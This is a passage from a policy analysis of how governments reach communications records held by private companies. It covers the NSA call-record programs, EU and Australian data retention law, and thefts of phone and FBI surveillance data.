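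Secrecy orders remove this protection. Microsoft received 1,823 of them in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of its legal demands from US law enforcement. The annual rate is about the same as in 2021, when Microsoft told Congress that it received up to 3,500 secret demands a year, many without legal justification, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*. Secrecy is most likely when the customer is the suspect, and the provider may then be the only party able to object. Microsoft can tell customers about a criminal demand once the secrecy order expires, but it says the law forbids it from ever revealing a FISA order.

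A company can also give records to the government without a demand. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions, such as when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This bar doesn't stop providers from selling non-content records to private buyers, who might pass them on to the government. Agencies have bought travel data in a similar way.

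The same bar complicates plans to make cloud companies report regularly on their customers' computing. An agency can't override a statute by regulation, so Congress would probably have to authorize the reports unless customers consented.

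## US phone records: from an NSA database back to the phone companies

American phone records are the closest thing to a direct comparison between a central government database and private retention. Until November 2015, the NSA kept a copy of nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. After that, only the companies held the full set, and the NSA had to ask for the records it wanted. Both systems produced very little intelligence, and the second ended within four years, after companies sent the NSA incorrect records.

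### The bulk database

A call detail record shows which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA's interest in collecting these records in bulk goes back to calls it failed to trace before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two of the hijackers had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from an apartment in San Diego. The NSA was listening to the Yemeni end but couldn't tell where the calls came from. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, later said that a database of American phone records would have brought up the San Diego number at once. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) points out that officials expected any attack to happen overseas, so tracing the calls was not a high priority.

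President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to collect phone records in October 2001 on his own authority. After the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005 that the government was wiretapping without warrants, one phone company became uneasy about handing over records without a court order. The government then turned to the secret foreign intelligence court, which from May 2006 ordered certain phone companies to send the NSA all their call records every day. The orders relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which required records to be "relevant" to an investigation, but the court interpreted this broadly enough to include records of people nobody suspected.

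The NSA broke the court's rules repeatedly between 2006 and 2009, so for part of 2009 it needed a judge's approval for most searches. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later said that the NSA and the court had lacked a shared understanding of how the complex system worked.

The public learned about the database in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that leads from the program had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. He soon attributed a similar number of cases to the NSA's bulk programs as a whole. By December he cited only eight cases in which the phone records had played a role.

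In January 2014, PCLOB, the federal privacy watchdog, found that the program had identified only one previously unknown terrorist suspect in the United States, Basaaly Moalin, who had supported the Somali militia al-Shabaab. The board concluded that the program had "only limited value", posed serious threats to privacy and should end. Two of its five members disagreed and would have kept the program with tighter rules. The President's Review Group had already found that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks".

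The records did have more modest uses. They helped analysts confirm other evidence, decide which leads were urgent, and rule people out, for example when a suspect's unknown contact turned out to be his car mechanic.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorize the collection. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than a month later, and the bulk collection stopped on November 28.

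### How the replacement worked

Under the new law, the phone companies held the records and searched them on the government's behalf. NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) describes the process, which went roughly as follows:

1. An NSA analyst identified a phone number, or another identifier such as a handset's serial number, that a suspected terrorist was using. The government asked the court to approve it, which required a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to international terrorism. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve it first and apply to the court within seven days.
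2. The NSA searched the records it already had for numbers that had been in contact with the approved one. It sent the approved number and these contacts to the phone companies.
3. The companies searched their own records and returned the matching ones in a standard format. Numbers in direct contact with the approved number were one "hop" away from it.
4. The companies also returned the call records of the first-hop numbers. Anyone who had been in contact with those was two hops away, and the law did not allow a third hop.
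5. The NSA repeated its queries for up to 180 days to pick up new calls. It could then ask the court to renew the order.

In the NSA's example, a suspect with a Washington number calls someone with a Maryland number, who calls another Maryland number. The court has to approve only the suspect's number. The NSA can then get a record of the first Maryland person's calls to the second Maryland number without anyone having to show that the first person did anything suspicious.

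Because the second hop happened automatically, a phone company had little chance to object to a particular search as Google had objected to the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*. The judge who approved the first number provided most of the outside oversight.

The NSA could keep the records it received for up to five years, or longer if it had used them in an intelligence report. Like FinCEN, it therefore built a partial central database from records that private firms held in full.

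Leaving the records with the companies also gave the government more data to search. A government fact sheet, *Implementation of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015), acknowledged that more records were open to queries than before. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Landau and Lubin that the agency gained access to more phone companies. He also said the burden of compliance had moved from the NSA to the companies, because the NSA no longer had to look after everyone's call records.

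### How 11 targets led to 19 million phone numbers

The NSA received more than 1.1 billion records in three years under fewer than 100 court orders. The 2018 figures in the table come from PCLOB's 2020 report on the new system.

| Year | Orders | Targets | Records received | Average per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151 million | 3.8 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
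| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434 million | 31 million |

Most of this growth comes from the second hop, as an example adapted from Landau and Lubin shows. Suppose a target exchanges calls and texts with 50 people, each of whom makes or receives 80 a day. Over 180 days, that is 50 × 80 × 180 = 720,000 calls and texts. If two phone companies each record every one, there are 1.44 million records.

The NSA could also search for the same phone under several identifiers, including its number, SIM card and handset. It counted every copy of a record separately, so if it used four identifiers for each phone and got the same record back each time, the total would be 5.76 million. The target's own calls and texts, at the same rate, would add only about 115,000.

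The result depends heavily on how many contacts people have and how often they call and text. With ten contacts who each make or receive ten calls and texts a day, the same method gives only about 158,000 records. Landau and Lubin also applied their method to the team that assassinated Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, in 2005. Its members used separate sets of phones for different parts of the plot and made personal calls on other phones. One of its leaders would have generated a little over 300,000 records in 180 days, less than a tenth of the NSA's average per order in 2016. But an order could also cover older records, and Landau and Lubin estimate that the companies kept about three years' worth.

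The 2018 records contained 19.4 million different phone numbers, or about 1.8 million for each target, which is too many for the targets' friends and their contacts to explain. The likely explanation is telemarketers and other businesses. If a telemarketer calls a target and has also called a million other people, the second hop can add all of their numbers. Landau and Lubin think telemarketers' use of fake caller numbers also explains why the records contained far more phone numbers than SIM cards (7.3 million) or handsets (5.3 million). Landlines, which have no SIM card, probably account for some of the difference too.

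The old database partly solved this problem. Because the NSA held all the records, its technicians could identify very busy numbers and put them on a "defeat" list that kept them out. Under the new system, the NSA often couldn't tell that a number was busy until the second-hop records arrived. The phone companies could see how many calls each number made and could have told the NSA.

Every query started from a specific number, so this was not bulk collection as the 2014 presidential directive defined it. But it probably was bulk collection under the definition the National Research Council committee preferred, because most of those 19.4 million numbers surely had nothing to do with terrorism.

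### Records that looked right but were wrong

In June 2018, the NSA announced that it had started deleting every call record it had received under the new law since 2015. Its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in some of the phone companies' data, which had also led to the NSA getting records it had no authority to receive. The agency said it was "infeasible to identify and isolate" the good records. In 2019 it again deleted the records it held.

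The NSA could check the format of a record but not whether its contents were accurate. If a company had mistakenly included a customer's name or location, which the law prohibited, the NSA's software could have detected it, but the software could not detect a wrong phone number in the right place. Rebecca Richards, the NSA's civil liberties and privacy officer, told Landau and Lubin that analysts could find such an error only by comparing the record with others.

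The NSA has not said publicly how the wrong numbers got there. Landau and Lubin suggest they came from the way networks connect calls to phones abroad. Suppose Bob, in the United States, calls Alice, a New Yorker visiting Paris. The call goes first to Alice's home exchange in New York, which queries the Paris exchange for a way to reach her. The Paris exchange creates a temporary number for this call, which looks like an ordinary phone number and expires if the New York exchange doesn't use it within ten seconds. The New York exchange uses it to connect the call, and might record the call under Alice's number, the temporary number or both.

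If the record contains only the temporary number, it shows Bob calling a number that isn't Alice's. If Bob is a target, the NSA would treat the temporary number as one of his contacts and ask the companies for its other calls. It might then receive records of people with no connection to Bob and miss Alice's.

This explanation fits what Richards said better than the theory that companies had sent location data, which the NSA's checks would have caught. But it is an inference, and other software faults could also put a wrong number into a record that looks normal.

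It is also unclear why the NSA couldn't separate the good records from the bad. Landau and Lubin note that the agency called this infeasible rather than impossible and refused to explain further. They think the program very likely ended because it no longer had much value. The system's design might also have made the records harder to separate, because first-hop numbers went into the NSA's own records and became part of its later queries. One wrong number could therefore have kept bringing in unauthorized records for months.

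The old bulk database probably contained similar errors, but they would have mattered less legally. The NSA was allowed to hold every record the companies sent, so a wrong number might mislead an analyst but did not make the collection unlawful. Under the new system, the NSA's right to receive one record could depend on whether another was accurate.

### Fifteen reports for about $100 million

The new system produced 15 intelligence reports in four years, according to PCLOB's 2020 report. Eleven repeated information already in the FBI's files, two contained information the FBI had received from other sources, and two contained information that was new to the FBI.

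The NSA had said that a program of similar length and cost would normally produce "thousands or tens of thousands of reports", according to the PCLOB passage that Landau and Lubin quote. In his own statement, PCLOB chairman Adam Klein put the expected number at hundreds or thousands. The actual number was far below both estimates.

Press accounts in 2020 put the cost of the system at about $100 million, or about $6.7 million for each report and $50 million for each one with new information. Much of the work was technically difficult because the system had to pass queries back and forth between several companies that stored their records in different ways. The government also expected to pay the companies millions of dollars for the equipment they needed.

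By spring 2019, the NSA had stopped collecting the records and had reportedly recommended ending the program, but the White House appeared to favor renewing the law without an expiry date. Landau and Lubin wanted Congress to repeal only the power to collect call records this way and to keep the law's ban on bulk collection. Congress did neither, and the ban lapsed in March 2020 along with the rest of the expanded business-records power.

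### Why the program failed

The low value of phone records is the best explanation for the program's poor results. The records led the NSA to one previously unknown suspect in the United States in the more than seven years it held them all. After the companies became responsible for holding them, the program produced two reports with new information in four years. If private retention had been the main problem, the central database should have done much better.

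The comparison isn't perfect, because terrorists were also changing how they communicated. In May 2015, a month before Congress passed the new law, Elton Simpson and another man attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. Simpson had communicated with an Islamic State recruiter, first on Twitter and then on an encrypted messaging app. Call records would not have shown those conversations. Ordinary people were moving to apps too. A text from one iPhone user to another, for example, usually travels over the internet and doesn't produce the kind of record the NSA appears to have been collecting.

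Landau and Lubin argue that anyone who studied these trends could have seen in 2015 that call records were losing their value. Chris Inglis, another former deputy director of the NSA, told them there was "some truth" to this. A former official told the *Washington Post* that the NSA itself would probably have dropped the bulk program if Snowden hadn't revealed it. But Congress focused much more on who should hold the records and how to protect privacy than on whether the records were useful.

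Landau and Lubin also believe the program was quite valuable when al-Qaeda's leaders directed attacks by phone. PCLOB's 2014 findings give little support to that view, although the program's early years overlapped with that period.

The two-hop rule accounts for most of the volume, with 98% of the records in the 50-contact example coming from the second hop. With only one hop, 40 such orders would have brought in about 4.6 million records instead of 235 million. The NSA also would not have requested more records based on a wrong number in a first-hop record. The second hop did give the NSA an automatic way to find people connected to a suspect through someone else, which its other powers lacked. But with so few useful reports, it is hard to argue that this justified collecting records on millions of phone numbers.

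Private retention partly caused the errors. Phone companies make call records to connect calls, send bills and plan their networks. A temporary number in a record might not interfere with any of these tasks, so a company would have little reason to notice or remove it. The NSA had a strong reason to want accurate numbers, but it could not see how the companies had produced them.

Better testing might have revealed the problem without a central database. The NSA could have made test calls between its own phones, including some roaming abroad, and checked whether the companies returned the right numbers. A few test calls might have missed a rare fault, but regular ones would have had a better chance of finding it before three years of records had built up.

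## Laws that make phone companies keep records: the European Union and Australia

After 2015, the NSA relied on call records that US phone companies kept mostly for their own purposes. European companies had less freedom to keep such records, because a 2002 EU privacy law required them to delete or anonymize data about a communication once they no longer needed it to carry the message or bill for it. A detective who wanted a year-old call record might therefore find that the company had already destroyed it.

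In March 2006, the European Union overrode that rule with its Data Retention Directive, which every member state had to turn into national law. Phone companies had to keep the phone numbers at both ends of each call, the subscribers' names and addresses, and the date, time and duration. For mobile phones, they also had to keep identifiers for the handset and SIM card and the cell where the call began. Internet companies had to keep log-in times, the recipients of emails and the IP address that identified each connection on the internet. The directive did not cover what people said or wrote, or which web pages they read.

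The EU set what companies had to store, and each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. "Competent national authorities" could get the records in specific cases, but national governments set almost all the other rules on access, including which authorities qualified, which crimes counted as serious and who had to approve a request.

### Why storage alone can violate privacy

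The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, struck down the directive in April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, ruling on challenges by an Irish rights group, an Austrian province and more than 11,000 individuals. The court held that making companies keep communications data "constitutes in itself an interference" with people's right to private life, and that access by officials is a further interference. This was so whether or not the data were sensitive or anyone had suffered inconvenience.

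The court reasoned that call times, contacts and locations, taken together, can show where people live, whom they see and what they do all day. It also said that people are likely to feel constantly watched if companies store their data and officials use it without telling them.

An interference can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that the records help police fight serious crime, and that the directive left the core of the right intact because companies didn't store the content of communications. But the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people without even a remote link to serious crime and people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It also didn't require a court or independent body to review requests for the data in advance.

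The last group of defects concerned how companies looked after the data. The directive let them consider cost when choosing how well to protect it, and did not ensure that they irreversibly destroyed it at the end of the retention period. It also did not require them to store the data inside the EU, where an independent authority could supervise them. These are weaknesses of private retention, because a company that keeps old records only to comply with the law has little commercial reason to spend money protecting them.

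In the CJEU's view, the state already interferes with everyone's privacy when it forces companies to build the store of records. Official access to those records is a second interference, and strict access rules limit it without removing the first. The ruling therefore weakens the view that private custody settles the privacy question. The US Supreme Court came close to that view in *Shultz*, because officials still needed legal process to see the banks' records.

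A skeptic could object that a record a company deletes unread has harmed nobody. This is a fair response to the court's point about feeling watched, since many customers probably never heard of the directive. It is a weaker response to the risk of theft or misuse, which lasts as long as the record does. Private custody still has some value on the court's reasoning, because a government that collected all the data itself would presumably commit both interferences against everyone at once.

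### What the court still allows

Striking down the directive did not automatically cancel the national laws based on it. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), a case about Swedish and British rules, the CJEU held that member states also could not impose general retention of location data and traffic data (who contacted whom, when and how) to fight crime. Countries could still order retention to fight serious crime if it was targeted, for example at certain people, places or periods.

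The court then made exceptions. Its *La Quadrature du Net* judgment of 2020, named after a French digital rights group, allowed general retention during a threat to national security and for some less revealing data. A second judgment with the same name, in 2024, concerned a French scheme for catching online pirates and relaxed the rules for IP addresses. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, and Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe the resulting rules, which amount roughly to this:

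| Data | Purpose | What a law may make companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security, during a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable | Data on everyone |
| Traffic and location data | Serious crime | Data on targeted people, places or periods |
| IP addresses of people going online | Serious crime | Data on everyone, for no longer than strictly necessary |
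| IP addresses of people going online | Any crime | Data on everyone, if kept strictly apart from other data |
| Names and other identity details | Any crime | Data on everyone |

Officials may use data only for the purpose that justified keeping it, or for a more important one. Police investigating a burglary therefore should not get location data that a company holds because of a terrorist threat.

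Governments have stretched these rules. According to one scholar whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, French authorities have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, which makes the exception permanent. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, say that general retention has become permanent in Denmark too. They also say Belgium's retention is targeted "in name" only, because its geographical criteria cover almost the entire country. If a law targets high-crime districts, airports, railway stations and government buildings, those areas can join up to cover nearly everyone.

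### Investigations that need old data

Governments reply that nobody can target retention at a crime that hasn't happened yet. After a murder, police may want to know who was near the victim last month, when neither the victim nor the killer was a target. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that fifteen governments that answered a Council survey in 2025 considered targeted retention insufficient. Estonia called it technically impractical. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and prosecutors, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it.

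Privacy groups prefer a "quick freeze", in which officials order a company to preserve what it already has on a suspect. Like the preservation requests that US investigators send to cloud companies, a quick freeze can't bring back deleted data. This limit matters most for internet crime, where an IP address may be the only lead and some companies keep it very briefly.

The case for keeping data for a long time is weaker. In figures that EU countries supplied for a 2011 review of the directive, about 70% of the data police requested were no more than three months old when they first asked for them, and about 90% were no more than six months old. Keeping data for two years instead of six months would therefore quadruple the amount stored to cover roughly the last tenth of requests. Those requests may matter more than their number suggests, because police often discover fraud and child sexual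 abuse late. Police also learn not to ask for data that no longer exist. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that they most often sought data up to a year old in countries with retention laws, but three to six months old in countries without such laws.

Many governments would rather restrict access to records than their retention. A paper by the Council of the EU, where the governments meet, reports that many of them thought only access rules and other safeguards could usefully make the whole system proportionate. This directly challenges the court's reasoning. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, objects that safeguards on access can't make up for missing limits on what companies store. The judges have also already heard the practical arguments, since about 20 governments submitted observations in the most important cases.

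### The European Commission's unfinished proposal

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has been working to replace the directive since 2023. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to finish assessing the options by March 2026 and propose a law by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that it had still not published the assessment. They thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. In late November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans", which suggests that it had not yet proposed a law.

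Most governments support common rules, typically requiring companies to keep data for about a year and never less than six months. At present, Italy in effect requires companies to keep phone and internet traffic data for six years for investigations of terrorism and organized crime, while Austria and Slovenia require no general retention. Germany has had no working retention duty since 2010, but its cabinet has approved a bill to make internet providers keep IP addresses for three months. Telecoms companies want governments to pay part of the cost, and Microsoft wants any duty limited to subscriber details and traffic data that companies already hold.

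A pending court case could give the Commission more room. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU, proposed allowing general retention of traffic and location data for purposes that include fighting crime. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), companies would have to keep the different categories of data in a "genuinely watertight separation" for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. He still considered the Belgian law before the court unlawful, partly because it required no such separation and let companies decide which data to keep.

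Szpunar argued that the existing rulings create security risks because companies have to keep a separate set of data for each purpose, and the overlapping copies make theft and misuse more likely. His remedy also has problems. Investigators often want to know who was at a given place at a given time, and it is unclear how they could find out if the data had to stay separate. If officials could join the categories whenever they had permission, the separation would depend on the access rules, which the court has never treated as enough. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were still considering the case in November.

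### Australia's two-year rule

In 2015, Australia passed a retention law similar to the EU directive that the CJEU had just struck down. Phone and internet companies must keep data on every customer's communications for two years, the longest period the directive allowed. They don't have to keep content or browsing histories.

The consultancy PwC estimated for the Australian government that setting up the scheme would cost companies between A$189 million and A$319 million, or roughly A$8 to A$13 per person in the country. The government contributed A$131 million, between about 40% and 70% of the estimate. Companies paid the rest and could charge agencies for answering individual requests.

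The law also cut the number of agencies with direct access from about 80 to about 20. These were mainly police forces, anti-corruption bodies and a few regulators, alongside the domestic intelligence service. They made about 300,000 authorizations a year in the late 2010s, or more than one for every 100 Australians. The number of people under investigation was much smaller, because one investigation can produce many authorizations.

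An agency's own senior officers approve these requests. Emily Howie of the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian advocacy group, argues that the scheme is the kind of general retention that the CJEU found to be a serious infringement of privacy. She adds that agencies can get the data without investigating a serious crime, asking a court or telling the person concerned. The main exception, which protects journalists' sources, requires a special warrant. In 2017, the Australian Federal Police admitted that an officer had obtained a journalist's call records without one.

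A parliamentary committee reviewed the scheme in 2020 and recommended keeping the two-year period. It was more critical of who could get the data. Companies kept the data under a law meant for about 20 agencies, but dozens of other bodies, including local councils, had continued to get phone data by using their own legal powers and an older telecommunications law. The committee recommended closing this route.

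### Whether retention helps solve crimes

The EU directive required governments to report how many requests companies answered, how old the data were and how many requests failed, but not whether the data helped solve a case. Police could not provide reliable figures for the 2020 study on how often the data had been decisive. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the CJEU, wrote in 2024 that the value of tracing communications "has not been demonstrated by any empirical data", though it had no doubt that the value could be considerable.

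Retained data were generally available in Germany in 2008, and the country's constitutional court struck down the retention law in March 2010. The share of crimes that police solved did not visibly change in any main category when the data became available or when they disappeared. Switzerland had retained phone data for about ten years by 2009, yet its police did not solve a systematically higher share of crimes than Germany's. But police register so many offenses that even a few hundred extra solved murders or frauds would hardly show in the totals, so the figures can't rule out a benefit in serious cases.

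*Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023) looked instead at whether retention prevents crime. It used data from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Because countries introduced retention laws at different times, it could compare regions with a new law to regions still without one. For example, if crime fell by 10% in the first group and by 4% in the second, this method would attribute a fall of about 6% to the law. The study also adjusted for differences in income, unemployment, age, education and population density.

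The study's main estimate is that total crime fell by 8.3% two years after a law took effect and by 9.7% after three. When countries cancelled their laws, crime rose by about 4%. The study found no effect on violent crime, but that comparison is unreliable because violent crime had already been following different trends in the two groups of regions.

These effects are large for a law about phone records, and the evidence for them is fragile. An older statistical method gave the opposite result, a small rise in crime. Maennig and Wilhelm had good reason to distrust that method, which can give misleading answers when laws start at different times. But their own estimate for the third year shrank from 9.7% to 5.9% when they stopped allowing for regional trends. They also calculated statistical uncertainty as if the 147 regions were separate cases, although only 12 countries made decisions about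 retention. Another national change at about the same time, such as a police reform, could affect every region in a country at once.

A later version of the study covered 11 countries and found that property crime fell by 7% to 8% after two years, according to the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026). The share of crimes solved rose only slightly. Maennig concludes that the laws worked mainly by making offenders more afraid of getting caught, and warns that the effect may fade as offenders adapt. Fear of getting caught is a possible explanation, but it is hard to see how offenders would have learned to fear the records if police solved only a slightly larger share of crimes.

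## Records stolen from phone companies and from the FBI

The EU's highest court objected to the retention directive partly because it let phone companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect stored data. In 2024 it emerged that American phone companies had neglected basic protections, and that Chinese hackers had taken call records and wiretap information from them. Two years later, hackers broke into an FBI system that holds similar data.

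### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed in September 2024 that the group had broken into American networks. The group breached at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, as Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*.

The hackers mostly used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that investigators found weak passwords and router flaws that companies could have fixed seven years earlier (Cantwell (2025), *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*).

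The government had some warning. A 2022 report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described phone network security as "perilous", but CISA withheld it until November 2026, when a privacy group's lawsuit led to its release. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the hacks. Better standards might well have helped, but not all of the report's warnings applied to this attack. One concerned SS7, an old system that phone networks use to connect calls. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in.

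In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. They had also accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers targeted Donald Trump and JD Vance, among others, while the two were running for office.

The court-ordered requests involve lawful intercept systems, the equipment phone companies must run to carry out wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires a carrier to be able to pick out one customer's communications and deliver them to the government without the customer noticing. In 2005 the FCC extended this duty to broadband companies and many internet phone services. Each interception requires a court order or other lawful authority, and an employee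 of the carrier must help activate it. These requirements restrain the police but are much less effective against an intruder who has taken over the carrier's systems.

A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even without recordings. Suppose the FBI is tapping the phone of a Chinese spy in Chicago. If his employers find his number on the list, they can bring him home, warn his contacts or use the phone to feed the FBI false information. Spies whose numbers are missing from the list can carry on with a little more confidence. Cantwell said the hackers could find out whom the government was wiretapping, including suspected Chinese spies.

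It is unclear whether the hackers have gone. The FBI's top cyber official told CyberScoop that they were "largely contained" and "dormant" (*Top FBI cyber official*), but in February 2026 one of his colleagues said the group still posed a broad threat (CyberScoop, 2026).

### AT&T's call records

In a separate theft in April 2024, hackers copied call and text records from AT&T's account with the cloud data company Snowflake. AT&T told investors in July that the records covered nearly all of its mobile customers, roughly 110 million people, mostly from May to October 2022. The records did not include names or the content of messages, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a number online. Some records identified cell towers, which showed roughly where a customer had been.

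The NSA used to collect phone records like these in bulk, and the President's Review Group had worried that they could be stolen. Leaving the records with a phone company did not prevent their theft. The thieves broke into many Snowflake customers' accounts the same way, using stolen passwords on accounts that did not require a second proof of identity.

Government retention rules explain little of this loss. The federal rule on toll calls covers 18 months, and by mid-April 2024 about nine-tenths of the six-month period was older than that. AT&T had therefore kept most of the stolen data longer than the rule could have required.

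### The FBI's surveillance data

On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in a system that stores data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices. A pen register records the numbers a phone dials, as in *Smith v. Maryland*, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. The system was unclassified but also held personal details of people the FBI was investigating. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* reports that the hackers exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets.

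In a notice quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), the FBI told Congress that the hackers got around its security controls by using the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. The hackers may have learned whom the United States was watching, much as Salt Typhoon did from the phone companies.

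Federal agencies had other serious breaches in 2026. In August, ransomware hit a Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives system that contained information about targets of investigations, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). In September, the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data on FBI staff. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the stolen data showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance.

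The National Crime Information Center, which hackers reportedly breached in November, is much closer to a central government database. Police nationwide use it to check warrants and criminal histories, so a false warrant could get someone arrested anywhere in the country. *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (Starks, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an investigation but gave no details. When the news broke, it was unclear whether the hackers had copied or changed any records. In *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026), a former FBI official warned that the hackers could threaten the accuracy of what officers see during encounters with the public.

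### The FinCEN Files

Insiders can also take records without hacking. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs). The reports described over $2 trillion in transactions and showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they suspected of crime.

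Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, pleaded guilty to giving SARs to a BuzzFeed reporter and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021. She regarded herself as a whistleblower. The public learned a lot from the leak, but the leak also exposed people whom a bank had only suspected and who had never had a chance to respond. The journalists had less than 0.02% of the SARs filed between 2011 and 2017. Edwards had access to far more through FinCEN's database, whereas a bank employee would mostly have been able to leak only that bank's SARs.

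### A security rule for phone companies, and its repeal

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required phone companies to secure their networks. Section 105 of the Act allows interception within a carrier's "switching premises" only with lawful authority and an employee's involvement. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had to keep hackers from listening in, and would be unlikely to do so without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity. It also proposed rules that would make carriers and many other communications firms write and follow plans for managing cyber risks.

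The FCC's new Republican majority repealed the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules in November 2025, by two votes to one. It argued that section 105 covers only part of a carrier's network, and that "interception" means capturing communications as they travel, not taking data from storage. It also said the FCC had to adopt formal rules before it could enforce the Act. The majority called the duty too vague and said carriers were already fixing flaws faster and sharing more information about threats.

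The point about stored data has some merit, because much of what Salt Typhoon stole was call records, and a ban on unauthorized wiretaps is an awkward legal basis for protecting stored records. A law that makes firms keep records should therefore include its own security requirements.

But the FCC's legal objections don't explain why it dropped the proposed rules too, since adopting rules after public comment was the procedure it said the law required. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, had offered to work with the majority on such rules, but it declined. She also pointed out that the securities and state laws the majority listed as existing protections had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute had defended the January ruling at a meeting with the FCC that July (EPIC, 2025).

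Debra Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told senators in December 2025 that carriers should be required to plan for cyber risks and let someone check that they follow the plan. She accepted that carriers might not be able to stop everything China does, but thought they should be held accountable for failing to install patches. A bill from September 2026 would instead set up a group to write voluntary security practices within 18 months, with optional certification by outside assessors, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

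Congress has also had trouble finding out whether the carriers fixed their networks. AT&T and Verizon said they had contained the attack and confirmed that the security firm Mandiant had assessed their networks. But they would not give Senator Cantwell the assessments, and Mandiant also refused, apparently on the carriers' instructions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. The assessments might contain details that would help other hackers, but the companies could have shown them to senators in private. In June 2025, a source told Nextgov/FCW that outside lawyers had instructed incident response staff at two large carriers not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon, according to the outlet's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*.

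### What custodians must disclose

A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact. Phone companies must also report many breaches of customer data to the FCC, law enforcement and the customers.

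A federal agency must tell Congress about a "major incident" within seven days of determining that one has occurred. Major incidents include breaches that are likely to harm national security and those that expose the personal information of at least 100,000 people, according to ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as 'Major Incident'*.

The test for agencies suits stolen surveillance data better. If a foreign government obtains a list of 200 wiretap targets from a phone company, the damage to national security could be severe, but investors might hardly care. Investors would care much more about a theft affecting millions of customers, even if the stolen data had little intelligence value.

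Phone companies and the FBI can both take a long time to tell the public about stolen records. AT&T learned of the theft from its Snowflake account in April 2024 but did not announce it for 12 weeks, because the Justice Department twice approved a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. About two weeks after the FBI noticed the 2026 intrusion, it sent Congress a brief notice. The Justice Department declared the intrusion a major incident on March 23, nearly five weeks after the investigation began. The department asked Congress to keep its fuller notice confidential, so the public learned most of the details from the press.

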